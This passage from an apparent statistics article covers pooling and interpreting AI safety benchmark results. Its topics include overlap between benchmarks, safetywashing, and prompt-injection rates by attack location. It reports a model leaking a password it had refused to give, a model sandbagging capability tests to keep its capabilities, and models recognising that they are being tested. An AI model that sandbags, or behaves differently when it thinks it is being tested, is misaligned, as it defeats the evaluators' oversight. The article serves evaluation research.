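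A more serious problem is that the AgentDojo scores may be the wrong way round. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on two of the same models. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks that arrived through a tool's output, whereas Li and colleagues report that every attack succeeded. Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 42% of the time on average, close to the 45% expected if the table's 0.55 is the share of attacks resisted. The two set-ups were not identical, but other results point the same way. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that single attempts at AgentDojo's usual kind of attack succeeded between 0% and 2.2% of the time on seven recent models.

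Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus a score called "security". They appear to have used the version of the benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests. The documentation, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, gives conflicting descriptions of the security score, as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. If the score was already the attack success rate, subtracting it from one would have reversed the ranking.

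This would change the main result. Recalculated from the published scores with the usual correction for ties, *W* is 0.19 (*p* about 0.67) with the scores unchanged and 0.56 (*p* about 0.01) with AgentDojo reversed. Grok 4.20 would then be the worst of the eleven models with complete data on all four benchmarks, and much of the agreement would come from that model. Without Grok 4.20 and InjecAgent, on which the other ten models all score zero, *W* falls to 0.48 (*p* about 0.17). Li and colleagues cite the agreement between workspaces as confirmation that the scores of 1.00 reflect real vulnerability, but that agreement would be the same if every workspace were reversed.

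Some disagreements remain because the evaluations measure different behaviors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same score on AgentHarm, but their rates on ODCV-Bench are 0.45 and 0.12, with intervals that do not overlap. These results are compatible because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests, which AgentHarm tests, and still cut corners under pressure, which ODCV-Bench tests.

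### Looking for the cause

Splitting tests into groups is the simplest case of meta-regression, which uses features of the tests to predict their effects:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + e_i$$

Let *x* be 0 for a chat test and 1 for an agent test. Then β₀ is the average chat effect, −0.30, and β₁ is how much higher the average agent effect is, 1.10. The estimate of τ² falls from 0.136 to zero, because the kind of test explains all the variation beyond chance. Evaluators can add other features to the model, such as the number of attempts, the grader or the length of the task.

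Each added feature needs more data. A common rule of thumb in medicine is at least ten studies per feature, and by that standard eight tests are too few for even one. The features must also vary separately. If all four agent tests used one grader and all four chat tests used another, a regression could not show whether the model's behavior or the grader caused the gap between the two sets of results. The evaluator would have to rerun the agent tests with the chat grader.

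Controlled experiments can find causes that a regression would miss. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models with the same malicious text planted either in a tool's output or in its description, keeping the tasks and scoring the same. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 swapped order between the two placements.

| Model | Attack success through tool output | Attack success through tool description |
|---|---:|---:|
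| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

A regression of attack rates on location alone would find a six-point difference, which an analyst might well dismiss. Location has a huge effect on some models, but in opposite directions, so the effect appears only when the analysis lets it vary by model. When Sakib and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical model of 6,830 attack attempts, the fit improved far more than chance could explain. They tested one main family of attack text and found that the attacker's goal mattered even more than the location.

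*On Task, Off Track* varied the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo's usual attacks, the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's task. On a single attempt, these attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5. When the attacker instead sought a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rates rose to 13.7% and 3.4%, respectively. An evaluator who saw only the first pair of rates would judge the two models equally vulnerable.

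### Hierarchical models

A random-effects model has one level above the tests. A hierarchical model can have several, so tests of the same kind can resemble one another more than tests of different kinds. For test *i* of kind *j*:

$$y_{ij} \sim N(\theta_{ij}, SE_{ij}^2), \qquad \theta_{ij} \sim N(\mu_j, \tau^2), \qquad \mu_j \sim N(\mu, \omega^2)$$

*N* stands for a bell curve with the given mean and variance. Each test has a true effect θ, each kind of test has an average μ*ⱼ*, and those averages vary around an overall mean. Hong and colleagues partially pooled results across laboratory tasks in the same way. In the Bayesian version, the evaluator also states beforehand how large τ and ω might plausibly be, then uses the data to update those beliefs. The model can use the raw counts of safe and unsafe outcomes, so the evaluator doesn't have to add an arbitrary constant when a test has no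 failures.

The choice of levels can affect how strong a warning the developer sees. With a single level, the model pulls every result towards the overall average. Agent 1 would drop from 0.8 to 0.33, an odds ratio of 1.39 instead of 2.23, and the warning would nearly disappear. If the model groups the agent tests separately, it pulls Agent 1 mostly towards the agent average, which is also 0.8. Pulling results towards a shared average makes sense only when the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect a larger effect from one test than from another, and knowing that half the tests involve software tools is such a reason.

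No statistical model can make up for missing tests, though. The four agent results are only about 1.5 times as probable if τ within that group is zero as if it is 0.3, so they barely help to choose between those values. If τ is zero, the 95% range for a new agent setting is 0.31 to 1.29, and the new model is worse throughout that range. If τ is 0.3, the range is −0.02 to 1.62, which just includes no difference at all. Which of these ranges an evaluator's result is closer to will depend on how much they expected agent settings to vary before seeing the data. The variance between kinds, ω², is even harder to estimate because there are only two kinds. Its estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, so a careful analyst would report the results under several priors.

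### Groupings chosen after the results

An evaluator who sees the results first can nearly always find a neat way to divide the tests, such as the split of these eight into chat and agent. Suppose two models are equally safe and eight equally precise tests differ only by chance. If the evaluator puts the four highest results in one group and the four lowest in the other, the difference between the groups will look statistically significant about half the time. Nobody would do this openly, but tests have many features (language, length, grader, author, date), and someone who tries enough of them may end up close to that division and then think of a good explanation for it. With ten unrelated groupings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

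Evaluators can guard against chance differences between groups of tests by naming the groups and the expected direction of the difference before running the tests, and by keeping the list of groupings short. In the invented example, the developer had a good reason to name chat and agent tests in advance, since the claim covers an assistant that does both. Even if the evaluator had tried all 127 ways to divide the eight tests into two groups, the Bonferroni-corrected *p*-value would still be about 0.01.

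Collecting new data is the way to find out whether an unexpected pattern is real. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had three models attack and defend against one another in 21 scenarios. As defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 25 of 315 contests, GPT-5.4 lost 30, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 53. Chance easily explains the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4. The gaps between models appeared far larger within individual scenarios, but most scenarios had few contests for each pair of models. The researchers therefore ran new contests in the scenarios with the largest gaps, 60 for each defender, with Opus as the attacker.

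| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| memleak | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| paperaccept | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The gaps persisted in the new contests. In one memleak contest, Opus refused a direct request for a password and later included it in an explanation. If the researchers had reported only the original small samples, readers could reasonably have suspected them of picking the most striking of 21 scenarios. The new contests still used a single attacker, so they show that these weaknesses are real but not how common they are in ordinary use.

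### The mean, the intended use or the worst case

When evaluation results differ, a developer could base a release decision on the average across tests, on the settings where people will use the model, or on the settings where it does worst. The average is the weakest basis because it depends on how many tests of each kind people happened to write, and the developer needs to judge the model's risk in use.

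The average over intended use is different because it weights each setting by how often it occurs. Suppose the old model behaves unsafely in 10% of chat tasks and 10% of agent tasks. The separate odds ratios then imply that the new model behaves unsafely in 7.6% of chat tasks and 19.8% of agent tasks, so its overall rate depends on how much of its use is chat and how much is agent tasks.

| Share of agent tasks | New model's overall rate of unsafe behaviour |
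|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 19.8% |

The new model is unsafe no more often than its predecessor only if agent tasks make up less than about 20% of its work. That break-even share ranges from 11% to 43% over the 95% interval for the agent effect alone. The developer also has to forecast the share of agent tasks, which last year's records will understate if users trust a more capable model with more agent work. These numbers are still far more useful than an overall odds ratio of 1.08, because the developer can use them to see what else it needs to find out. It can also see the option of releasing the model for chat alone, which isn't visible from the average.

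Results from the setting where a model will be used should count for more than results from other settings. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work, with malicious instructions hidden in the material they handled. The attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% or 12.5% of cases, depending on the software around the model, and against GPT-5.4 in 58.1% or 59.1%. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack through tool outputs in AgentDojo, but that result would have been a poor guide for a law firm.

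Weighting by frequency works when harms are moderate and add up, so that fewer failures in one setting can offset more in another. It doesn't work when a single failure would be catastrophic, because good results elsewhere can't offset it, or when an attacker chooses the setting. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), a software company's blog post, cites figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card. In a restricted coding environment, an attacker who adapted to the model's responses failed in all 200 attempts. In an environment where the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Averaging the 200-attempt rates for the two environments gives 39%, but this average isn't useful because an attacker who can reach the graphical interface will target it.

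Averages across models also hide bad cases. Sakib and colleagues compared attacks through tool outputs with attacks through tool descriptions, and calculated how much testing outputs alone understates a model's risk in the worse location. The mean was 9.1 points but the median was 1.4, because two of the 13 models accounted for most of the total. Only two models had attack rates of 10% or less through tool outputs, and both exceeded 10% through tool descriptions.

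The worst of several noisy results is usually bad partly by luck. If two models were equally safe and the developer compared them on eight tests, each with a standard error of 0.5, the worst result would show a log odds ratio of 0.71 on average, an apparent doubling of the odds. A developer who always acted on the worst raw number would therefore hold back almost every model. The developer should instead rerun the worst test with more trials or use a hierarchical estimate that allows for chance, and should consider only settings that users or attackers can reach. For the invented assistant, this means running more agent trials, starting with the tasks where a harmful step could not be undone.

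## Overlap between benchmarks

The pooled results so far treat each test as a separate source of evidence, but real evaluations often repeat one another. An evaluator who counts a repeat as new evidence will report an interval that is too narrow.

Some benchmarks share material. For example, JailbreakBench took some of its harmful requests from the older AdvBench. Evaluators may also reuse a model's answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gave the prompts of five safety benchmarks to 13 open models, generated one answer per model and prompt, and ran every answer through all five benchmarks' scorers. This isolates differences between scorers, but a model's five scores all come from the same sample of its behaviour. If the model happened to refuse unusually often in that sample, all five scores would look better.

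Tests with different wording can share a template. In SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, nearly every task requires a model to read a bug report, find the code, edit it and run tests. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, lists 20 categories. Sha and Zhao compared 109 models' scores on them and found that the categories form seven distinct groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript count as three categories but measure much the same skill.

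Tests with different authors and tasks can also depend on the same ability. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, point out that Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives results from four tests of pointing at things in an image. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four measures of twelve models into a composite safety score, but two of the measures correlate at 0.996, so in effect one result gets half the weight. The paper acknowledges this and uses the composite only as a description.

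*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures redundancy between test items both by their wording and by how similarly they rank models, because a search for duplicate text would catch only the prompts that benchmarks share.

### Prompts from one template

Suppose an evaluator writes 520 prompts from 52 templates, ten from each. The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures how strongly prompts from the same template succeed or fail together. It is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between templates.

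For example, a model might fail on 20% of prompts from half the templates and on none from the other half. Its overall failure rate is 10%, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance between templates is 0.01, and *r* is 0.01/0.09, or 0.11. With *m* prompts per template, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

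$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r = 1 + 9 \times 0.11 \approx 2.0$$

The 520 prompts are equivalent to about 260 independent ones. If *r*, the correlation between results on prompts from the same template, were 0.3, they would be equivalent to 141. The upper bound on the harm rate after a run with no harmful responses would then be roughly 2.1%, compared with 0.57% for 520 independent prompts. Even a small *r* matters when there are few templates. If all 520 prompts came from five templates, an *r* of 0.05 would make them equivalent to 85 independent prompts.

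Writing new templates is a better use of effort than writing more prompts from the same ones, which soon adds little. With 52 templates and a correlation (*r*) of 0.3 between prompts from the same template, even an unlimited number of prompts would give only as much information as 52/0.3, or about 173, independent prompts.

When a test run has no failures, the evaluator cannot see whether failures cluster by template, so the estimate of *r* has to come from an earlier model or a similar test. The design effect for one model's failure rate can also overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two models. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same templates, some of the variation cancels out.

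### Averaging tests with correlated errors

The same arithmetic applies to whole tests. If *m* tests each have standard error σ and the random errors of every pair correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The effective number of evaluations is how many independent tests would give an equally precise average:

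$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the four invented chat tests share many prompts, so that their errors correlate at 0.6. Together they count as only 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent tests. The average log odds ratio is still −0.30, but its standard error rises from 0.125 to 0.21. The 95% interval widens to between −0.71 and 0.11, so the evidence that the new model is safer in chat is no longer statistically significant. Adding more chat tests with the same overlap cannot raise the effective number of tests above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

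If the agent tests overlap less, with errors that correlate at 0.2, they count as 2.5 independent tests. Their interval widens to between 0.18 and 1.42, which still excludes zero. The difference between agent and chat results is still 1.10. If chat errors are independent of agent errors, its interval runs from 0.36 to 1.84, which also excludes zero.

### Models for correlated estimates

When correlations and standard errors vary from test to test, the evaluator can put them in a covariance matrix, **V**. Each diagonal entry is a test's squared standard error. Each other entry is the correlation between two tests' errors multiplied by both standard errors, which gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0375 for a pair of chat tests. With **y** as the list of results and **1** as a column of ones, the pooled estimate is

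$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{\mathbf{1}^\top \mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top \mathbf{V}^{-1}\mathbf{1}}}$$

When the tests are independent, this reduces to inverse-variance weighting. With the correlations above, the chat tests' share of the weight falls from 80% to 70%, and the common-effect average of all eight tests, which still combines two very different effects, moves from −0.08 to 0.03.

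Pooling results with a covariance matrix can produce strange estimates if the assumed correlations are wrong. Suppose two tests have standard errors of 0.25 and 0.5 and an assumed correlation of 0.6. The second test then gets a weight of −8%. If the results are 0.2 and 0.6, the pooled estimate is 0.17, which is lower than either. That is correct if the correlation is 0.6, because both tests probably err in the same direction, the less precise one by more. If the correlation is only a guess, ordinary inverse-variance weights with a wider standard error are safer.

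Multilevel models, such as the hierarchical model that grouped chat and agent tests, allow the true effects of similar tests to be alike but usually treat their random errors as independent. If four chat tests share prompts and the new AI model happens to do well on those prompts, the multilevel estimate may wrongly show a general improvement in chat. The evaluator can prevent this by including the covariance matrix of the errors in the multilevel model.

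These models can also show where variation comes from. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied one to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In their analysis, who had contributed a language model accounted for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture or deployment type did.

Robust variance estimation, which Hedges and two colleagues introduced to meta-analysis in 2010, doesn't require the correlations. The evaluator sorts the tests into clusters that are independent of one another, with any amount of overlap inside each. The standard error then comes from how far each cluster as a whole lies from the pooled estimate:

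$$SE = \frac{1}{\sum w_i}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\Big[\sum_{i \in j} w_i (y_i - \hat\theta)\Big]^2}$$

The method works well with dozens of clusters, and corrections exist for smaller numbers, but a release evaluation may have only a few. If the chat and agent tests form two clusters, the standard error of the common-effect average is 0.25 with one degree of freedom. The 95% interval then runs from about −3.2 to 3.1, which is too wide to be useful.

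### When the correlation is unknown

An evaluator with access to the logs can often estimate the correlation. If two tests have *n*₁ and *n*₂ prompts, share *s* of them and reuse the answers, their errors correlate at roughly

$$\rho \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Scores on two 360-prompt tests that share 216 prompts would have a correlation of 0.6. If the model answered the shared prompts separately for each test, and differences between prompts accounted for half the variance, the correlation would be 0.3.

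A bootstrap handles more complicated overlap. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping prompts from the same template together, and recalculates every test's result from the same draw. After several thousand repetitions, the correlation between the recalculated results estimates the correlation between the tests' errors. The bootstrap cannot detect a mistake that a shared grader makes every time, because the mistake is present in every draw.

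Without logs, the evaluator can try a range of correlations.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of tests | Interval, four chat tests | Interval, four agent tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.0 | −0.55 to −0.05 | 0.31 to 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.61 to 0.01 | 0.18 to 1.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.66 to 0.06 | 0.07 to 1.53 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.71 to 0.11 | −0.02 to 1.62 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.79 to 0.19 | −0.18 to 1.78 |

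The chat interval includes zero once the correlation between tests exceeds 0.17, roughly the correlation we would see if every pair of 360-prompt chat tests shared about 60 prompts and answers. The agent interval excludes zero up to a correlation of about 0.55. The unfavorable result for agent tasks is therefore much more robust to overlap than the favorable result for chat, even though the individual chat tests are more precise.

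Assuming a high correlation is cautious when the results are reassuring, but it also weakens evidence of a problem. At an assumed correlation of 1, the agent tests no longer show a significant deterioration. This does not show that the new model is as safe as the old one, because the data are still compatible with its odds of unsafe behaviour being almost six times as high.

Overlap would also help explain why the chat tests agree so closely. A *Q* as low as theirs (0.32) would occur by chance only about 4% of the time if the tests were independent, but about 15% of the time if their errors correlated at 0.6. Shared errors cancel out when the evaluator compares overlapping tests, so *Q* can also miss real disagreement between them.

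### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Most published work on overlap measures how *scores* correlate across models. A high correlation means that two tests rank models similarly. Pooling results for one model depends instead on how the tests' *errors* correlate, which is whether chance tends to shift both results for that model in the same direction. Two tests can have highly correlated scores without highly correlated errors, or the reverse.

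Suppose two tests each estimate a rate of unsafe behaviour for many models. On both tests, the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each score has a random error of 3 points.

- *Separate prompts, same behaviour.* Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, each on its own independently written prompts. Every model has the same true rate on both, and the errors are unrelated.
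- *Same conversations, different behaviours.* One test counts harmful advice and the other counts leaks of private data, in the same recorded conversations. Models that do badly on one are no more likely to do badly on the other. But some conversations provoke both failures, so an unlucky sample raises both scores, and the errors correlate at 0.9.

The correlation between scores is their covariance divided by their variance, which is 15²/(15² + 3²) = 0.96 for the separate prompts and 0.9 × 3²/(15² + 3²) = 0.03 for the shared conversations.

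| | Correlation of scores across models | Correlation of errors | Effective number of tests for one model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompts, same behaviour | 0.96 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Same conversations, different behaviours | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

Someone estimating a single model's rate of unsafe behaviour should keep both tests in the first pair, because the second test halves the variance of the estimate. The high correlation between their scores is another reason to pool them, since it suggests that both measure the same thing. A leaderboard designer, who wants to compare models, would call the pair redundant and drop one test. Averaging the two scores in the second pair would barely reduce the random error, even though that pair looks diverse on a leaderboard.

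If a dozen tests all rank models alike, they may all be measuring the same ability and could miss a danger that depends on something else. The correlation between scores therefore matters for coverage, but it would be a mistake to use it in the formula for the effective number of evaluations.

### How much capability benchmarks share

Researchers usually study how benchmarks relate to each other with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the columns that capture the most variation between models. If every benchmark ranks models alike, the first component captures nearly all of that variation. Factor analysis is similar, but is designed to separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each.

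Sha and Zhao summarise the result as an effective dimensionality (ED). If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of variance on each component,

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The first principal component explains 75.6% of the variance in scores across the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. If the other five components split the rest equally, the effective dimensionality (ED) would be 1/(0.756² + 5 × 0.049²), or about 1.7, close to the measured 1.66. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), rank 4,576 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Dropping MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02.

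ED differs from the effective number of evaluations even when all the correlations are equal. For *m* standardised scores that all correlate at *r*, ED is *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*²), whereas the effective number uses *r* in place of *r*². Four tests that correlate at 0.6 have an ED of 1.9 and an effective number of 1.4. Noise can also raise a benchmark's ED, making it look broader than it is. BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, has an ED of 29 for full results, the second highest of the 22 benchmarks in the study, after a variant of itself. Only eight or nine of its components exceed what shuffled data would produce, and only two or three reappear reliably when the researchers split the models into two halves.

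More recent models show a similar concentration. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work. Across the 96 configurations with complete scores, each a model at one reasoning setting, the first component explains 79.4% of the variance. Navasardyan and Davtyan found less concentration in scores on spatial and robotics benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found more concentration, but with few models and benchmarks.

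| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on first component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 | 55% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a first component tends to explain a larger share of the variance when there are fewer benchmarks. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, which Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication, so 4,576 entries provide much less evidence than 4,576 unrelated models would.

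Part of the shared variation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate across several years of releases. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variance of the leading factor. Adjusting for it lowers that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points. Krakauer reports that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence of growing specialisation.

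The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, in a selection of 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard. A developer comparing a model with its predecessor needs to know whether changes in one test's scores go with changes in another's, and correlations across a wide range of models are a poor guide to that.

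Overlap also affects rankings. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicate benchmarks, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine. The comparison shows how much a model can gain when benchmarks count its best skill twice, though neither ranking is the correct one.

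### One number for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes advantage of this overlap. Epoch AI, a research group, uses it to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale, so that people can compare models that took different tests. The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit exams of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the basic model, which gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α:

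$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Testing some of the same models on different benchmarks makes it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale, just as a teacher could compare two exams if a few students sat both.

The case for one number depends on how well benchmarks agree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is only a little higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

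Zhu tested how much a single index misses by hiding each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but the three factors did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

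*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index's units to IQ points because the modelling assumptions determine their spacing, so five points at the top of the scale need not represent the same improvement as five at the bottom. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four capabilities, but four of its ten runs settled on a somewhat different solution.

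A large jump in the index is a good reason to repeat dangerous-capability tests before deciding whether to release a model. Skipping them because the index changed only slightly is risky, since a model can improve sharply at virology while its average score barely changes.

### Safety scores that track capability

If safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and proposes a test for it. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of results from twelve capability benchmarks, which explained 70.8% of the variance. They correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks.

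*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by Ren and colleagues, reports high correlations with capability for around half the benchmarks they examined. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which researchers then used as alignment tests, measure how well answers suit human preferences. Their correlations with capability were 0.79 and 0.62, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

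When a safety score correlates highly with capability, a better score is weak evidence that a particular safety method worked, and several such scores are not independent evidence that it did. The scores can still be accurate, since more capable models may really make fewer careless mistakes. The models in the study are now old, and later work has found less uniform results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that separated models well and ranked them reliably. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole model families, because related models get similar scores. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close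 to zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks with the same label, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

BBQ, a common test of social bias, may also measure reasoning ability. One question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. The format of the tests was also a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept they were supposed to measure.

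On agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation between safety scores and capability depends on the metric. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on four such benchmarks. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether recorded agent runs were unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe runs correlated at 0.71 with scores on the exam benchmark MMLU. The share of safe runs that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about safetywashing from the same answers.

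Correlations based on few models were unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe runs on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. More capable models also seemed more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and avoiding such acts weakened from −0.44 in 21 models to −0.16 in 40.

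AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test showed the clearest agreement. After adjustment for knowledge, their scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate. The result supports treating them as measures of related behaviour, but it does not show whether their errors for a particular model are independent.

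Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how closely rankings of the 13 models agreed across benchmarks for the same harm, and compared this with how closely they agreed across harms within a single benchmark.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
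| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

For privacy, a model's rank depended more on whose benchmark it took than on whether the questions concerned privacy. The sample is small, and because the researchers matched harms by label, two "privacy" sets may cover quite different things. The scorers disagreed on some prompts about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. One scorer objected to any substantial explanation, while another objected only to usable instructions. A developer claiming that a model protects privacy should first decide which disclosures the claim covers, then choose or write prompts about those.

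## Errors that affect every evaluation at once

When evaluations share prompts, their random errors are correlated, but an evaluator can still reduce those errors by writing new prompts. Shared bias pushes many evaluations in the same direction, so adding more evaluations with the same bias does not average it away. If one lenient grader marks 40 tests, all 40 results will make the model look safer than it is.

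The result of test *i* is then the true effect θ, plus a bias *b* that all the tests share, plus the test's own random error *e*. If σ is each test's standard error and *s_b* is the evaluator's uncertainty about the bias, the variance of the average of *m* tests is

$$y_i = \theta + b + e_i, \qquad \text{Var}(\bar y) = s_b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Adding tests shrinks only the second term. The table uses independent errors of 0.25, as in the invented chat tests, and a shared error of 0.3.

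| Number of tests | Standard error if the evaluator ignores the bias | Total error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The total error never falls below 0.30, but the error the evaluator would report keeps falling as tests are added. A supposed 95% interval would contain the true effect about 55% of the time with 4 tests and 20% of the time with 40.

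Comparing two models removes most of a bias that affects both equally. If a grader misses half of each model's unsafe answers, true rates of 10% and 18% appear as 5% and 9%, but the log odds ratio only falls from 0.68 to 0.63. The comparison is misleading when the bias differs between the models, for example because one model is better at recognising tests.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may avoid harmful acts it would otherwise carry out, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also underperform on purpose in a capability test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 doing this to avoid losing capabilities. A model can also look more dangerous than it is, because if it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people.

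*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recognise tests. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest.

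Asking models outright whether they are being tested gives something close to an upper limit on how often they recognise tests, provided they answer honestly. Searching their written reasoning for mentions of tests gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The size of the bias depends on how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which neither method measures.

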